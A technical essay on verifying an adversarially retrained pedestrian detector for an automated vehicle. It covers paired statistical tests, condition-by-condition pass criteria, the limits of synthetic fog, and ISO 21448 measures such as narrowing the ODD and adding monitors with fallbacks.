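An overall error rate limits the error rate in each condition, because a condition can't contribute more errors than there are in total. If the overall rate is E, the rate in a condition that makes up a share w of the inputs is at most E/w. If fog makes up 10% of the inputs, an overall rate of 7.2% allows a rate of up to 72% in fog, so the limit is too loose to be useful. The network would need an overall rate of at most 0.2% to guarantee at most 2% in fog this way. It is nearly always easier to measure the error rate in fog separately.

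### Passing before retraining does not imply passing afterwards

Test results from before adversarial training may no longer hold afterward, even though only the network's weights have changed. Ryan and McDermid argue that the conditions a network can handle differ from those its designers wrote down, and that an update can substantially change what it can handle. When that happens, the safety analysis has to change too. AMLAS likewise applies its deployment stage to a component's first release and to every update.

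Much of the safety case still applies after the network is replaced. The list of hazards, the requirements and the definition of the ODD don't depend on the network's weights, and the test images remain useful as long as nobody trained on them. But the tests have to be rerun on the new network, and any settings elsewhere in the vehicle that were based on the old network's behavior have to be derived again, such as the confidence below which the vehicle slows down. Training against ℓ∞ attacks can make a network overconfident on unfamiliar images, so the old threshold might no longer catch them.

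A paired test is an efficient way to compare the two networks. Both classify the same images, and the developer counts the cases where only one of them is right. Here is an invented result for 1,000 fog images, consistent with error rates of 10% and 27%:

| | Retrained network right | Retrained network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old network right** | 700 | 200 |
| **Old network wrong** | 30 | 70 |

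Retraining made 20% of the images newly wrong and 3% newly right, a loss of 17 points. With b newly wrong and c newly right images out of n, the estimated loss and its 95% margin of error are

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \pm\,\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For b = 200 and c = 30, the margin of error is 2.8 points, so the true loss is probably between 14.2 and 19.8 points. Testing each network on its own 1,000 images would require twice as many images and give a margin of 3.3 points. Pairing also lets a developer see which images had different results. The developer can look through the 200 new failures and might find, for example, that most show distant people in dark clothing.

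The full check could go as follows:

1. Before testing, set the largest acceptable loss for each condition. If the old network misses 3% of pedestrians in light fog and the requirement allows 5%, the loss can be at most 2 points.
2. Run both networks on the same images for every condition and severity in the ODD, including clear weather.
3. Compute the loss and its 95% interval for each combination.
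4. Pass the retrained network on a combination if the whole interval lies below the acceptable loss, and fail it if the whole interval lies above.
5. If the interval includes the acceptable loss, collect more images.

Step 5 guards against the common mistake of taking a non-significant difference to mean that retraining did no harm. Suppose that in light fog 45 images out of 1,000 become newly wrong and 35 newly right. Accuracy falls by 1 point, give or take 1.8. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference, but the true loss could be as high as 2.8 points, which is more than the 2 points allowed. If the proportions stay the same, it would take about 3,100 images to show that the loss is within the limit.

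When a network has to pass a test for every condition, adding conditions makes a good network more likely to fail by chance, though it doesn't make it easier for a bad network to pass. If there are 20 independent tests and a good network passes each with 90% probability, it passes all of them only 12% of the time. The sample for each condition therefore has to be large enough that a good network rarely fails.

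The formula assumes that the images are independent, but frames from the same video are not. A thousand frames from five foggy drives may provide little more information than five independent images would. The comparison should therefore count each encounter with a pedestrian once, and it may still need a statistical correction for encounters on the same drive. For a detector, the developer also has to compare false alarms and the position of the boxes, because a network can miss fewer pedestrians by producing more false detections.

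The paired test compares the retrained network with the old one. Another kind of test measures how much a disturbance such as fog lowers a single network's performance. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a test of this kind from Confiance.ai, a French research programme. It defines a robustness requirement as the largest tolerable change in a model's behavior at a given intensity of disturbance, then compares the model's results on images with and without the disturbance. If the change is slightly too large, the engineer lowers the intensity until the model passes, which shows how much disturbance it tolerates.

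This procedure could approve the wrong network if used on its own. When the brightness of CIFAR-10 images changed, the standard network's accuracy fell by 1.4 points, from 96.3% to 94.9%, while the adversarially trained network's fell by 0.2, from 87.3% to 87.1%. With a tolerance of 1 point, only the adversarially trained network would pass, although the standard one makes far fewer mistakes on the altered images. A developer therefore also needs to set a minimum accuracy for each condition.

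The final tests should use the software that will go into the vehicle. In the AMLAS example, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter version of the network with less precise weights, so Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification on that hardware. Adversarial training and compression may each reduce accuracy somewhat, and only a test of the final version shows the combined loss.

### Synthetic fog does not stand in for real fog

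Foggy photographs with pedestrians at known distances are hard to collect, so developers have a strong incentive to make their own. AMLAS allows this. In the stop-sign example, synthetic images were added because the data contained too few images of heavy rain. Paterson and colleagues also edit existing images when they can't find real examples of a difficult combination. But the National Academies warn that a system trained on simulated data can do worse in reality.

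Performance in benchmark fog poorly predicted how well street-scene models did in real fog. Benchmark fog also doesn't vary with distance, so it can't show whether a model can detect a pedestrian at 40 metres when visibility is 100 metres.

A developer could repair the inference by checking the synthetic fog against a smaller set of real recordings. One way is to film the same streets in clear weather and in fog, add synthetic fog to the clear recordings at the visibility measured in the real fog, and compare how much the detector's accuracy drops in each. If the drops match at several visibilities and distances, the synthetic images can fill in cases missing from the real set. The comparison should include the adversarially trained network, because synthetic fog that reproduces the standard network's drop in accuracy may not do so for a network that relies on different features.

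Without such a check, synthetic fog is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. A large drop in performance in synthetic fog is a good reason to collect real recordings before release, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model can handle real fog, since the synthetic images may lack whatever makes real fog difficult.

### Where adversarial training can support the claim

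Adversarial training can still have a place in a safety case. Abrecht and colleagues name it as a mitigation for adversarial examples, and a network that fails after a tiny change to its input is a safety problem. If the vehicle has to resist adversarial attacks, the safety case needs a separate claim about them, and adversarial training is the obvious way to achieve that resistance. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, so much of the argument for that claim will fall under other standards.

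A safety claim about attacks has to match the kind of attack used in training. Ordinary adversarial training prepares a network for small changes across the whole image, while an adversarial patch, as in Abrecht and colleagues' stop-sign example, changes a small part of the image by a large amount. A claim about patches therefore needs its own tests, even if the network does well at ε = 8/255.

Adversarial training can also support a claim about noise. It almost halved the error rate under shot noise on CIFAR-10-C, and the link between adversarial examples and errors in random noise gives a theoretical reason for the gain. Sensor noise is part of many ODDs, since cameras produce more of it in low light. The safety case could include the claim that the detector misses no more than a stated share of pedestrians at a given noise level. Adversarial training would explain how the network meets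 that limit, and tests with the vehicle's own camera would provide the evidence that it does.

Those tests are necessary even for noise. Large adversarially trained ImageNet networks did no better than standard ones on Gaussian noise, and one did clearly worse. Abrecht and colleagues stress that mitigations and their evaluation are usually specific to one system and need adapting for other uses. Photographs taken in low light also tend to have low contrast, which adversarially trained networks often handle badly. A network could therefore pass a test with noise added to daylight pictures and still be worse at night.

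The developer should also compare adversarial training with alternatives. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, adding random noise to half of each training batch helped with noise at least as much as adversarial training did. Abrecht and colleagues also list sensor fusion, which combines the camera with other sensors such as lidar or radar, as a defense against attacks. Fusion can leave the camera network unchanged, so the network's earlier fog results remain valid, but the combined system needs its own tests.

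### What to do when a condition fails

Suppose the retrained detector passes in clear weather, rain and noise but fails in fog. The simplest response is to keep the old network and find another defence against attacks. If the manufacturer needs the retrained network, it can apply three kinds of measure from ISO 21448: modifying the system, restricting its function and handing over control.

**Retraining** is one way to modify the system. A smaller perturbation radius, AugMix or training on realistic weather would be reasonable to try, given their benchmark results. Each new candidate has to repeat every test, including those the last one passed, because a change that helps in fog could make the network worse in other conditions. If developers keep choosing networks by their results on the same images, those results will become too optimistic. AMLAS therefore has developers compare candidates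 on a separate test set and keep the verification data for the end. Ryan and McDermid would retrain only when a gap poses a severe enough risk and there is no better way to manage it.

**Narrowing the ODD** means that the manufacturer no longer claims safe operation in some or all fog. This works if the failure is limited to conditions that the vehicle can avoid. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network lost 32 points in the heaviest fog, but it also lost about 8 points in the lightest fog and roughly the same on clean images. If the largest acceptable loss is 2 points, even excluding all fog isn't enough. If the requirement is instead 85% accuracy, the network passes in the lightest fog, with 86.8%, and fails at the next level, with 84.7%, so the boundary would lie between those two levels.

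A vehicle whose ODD excludes fog can still enter a fog bank mid-trip. Under ISO 34503, it therefore needs a way to detect that it has left the ODD and a fallback manoeuvre, such as slowing down and stopping in a safe place. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle can complete this manoeuvre safely while its detector is already performing poorly.

**Monitoring with a fallback** can also keep a weak network within its limits. In the example where fog makes up 10% of operation, suppose a monitor recognises fog 90% of the time. The network operates in unrecognised fog for 1% of total operation. At its 27.37% error rate in fog, this adds 0.27 points to the overall error rate, less than the 1.00 points from the standard network without a monitor. If the monitor also gives a false alarm in 2% of fog-free conditions, the vehicle slows down or stops needlessly for another 1.8% of operation.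 The monitor does not reduce the 9 points that the network loses in clear weather.

The calculation assumes that the detector does no worse in fog the monitor misses than in other fog. This may be false if the monitor and the detector use the same camera. The National Academies point out that a monitor built with machine learning also makes errors, which can themselves threaten safety. A monitor based on the detector's own confidence is especially risky after adversarial training, for the same reason that old confidence thresholds are. A separate visibility sensor would be less likely to fail when the detector does.

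Sahu and Carlan suggest estimating the leftover risk from the inputs that pass the monitor but on which the component still fails. For the pedestrian detector, this means running the monitor and the detector on real foggy recordings and counting the pedestrians that the detector misses while the monitor raises no alarm. Paterson and colleagues suggest that the vehicle switch to another component or operating mode when the monitor raises an alarm. The National Academies give the example of a vehicle that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead and slows down as it approaches, which gives the vision system a better view and more time to recognise the object. The vehicle can hand control to a driver only if it has one, and the driver may not see any better in the fog.
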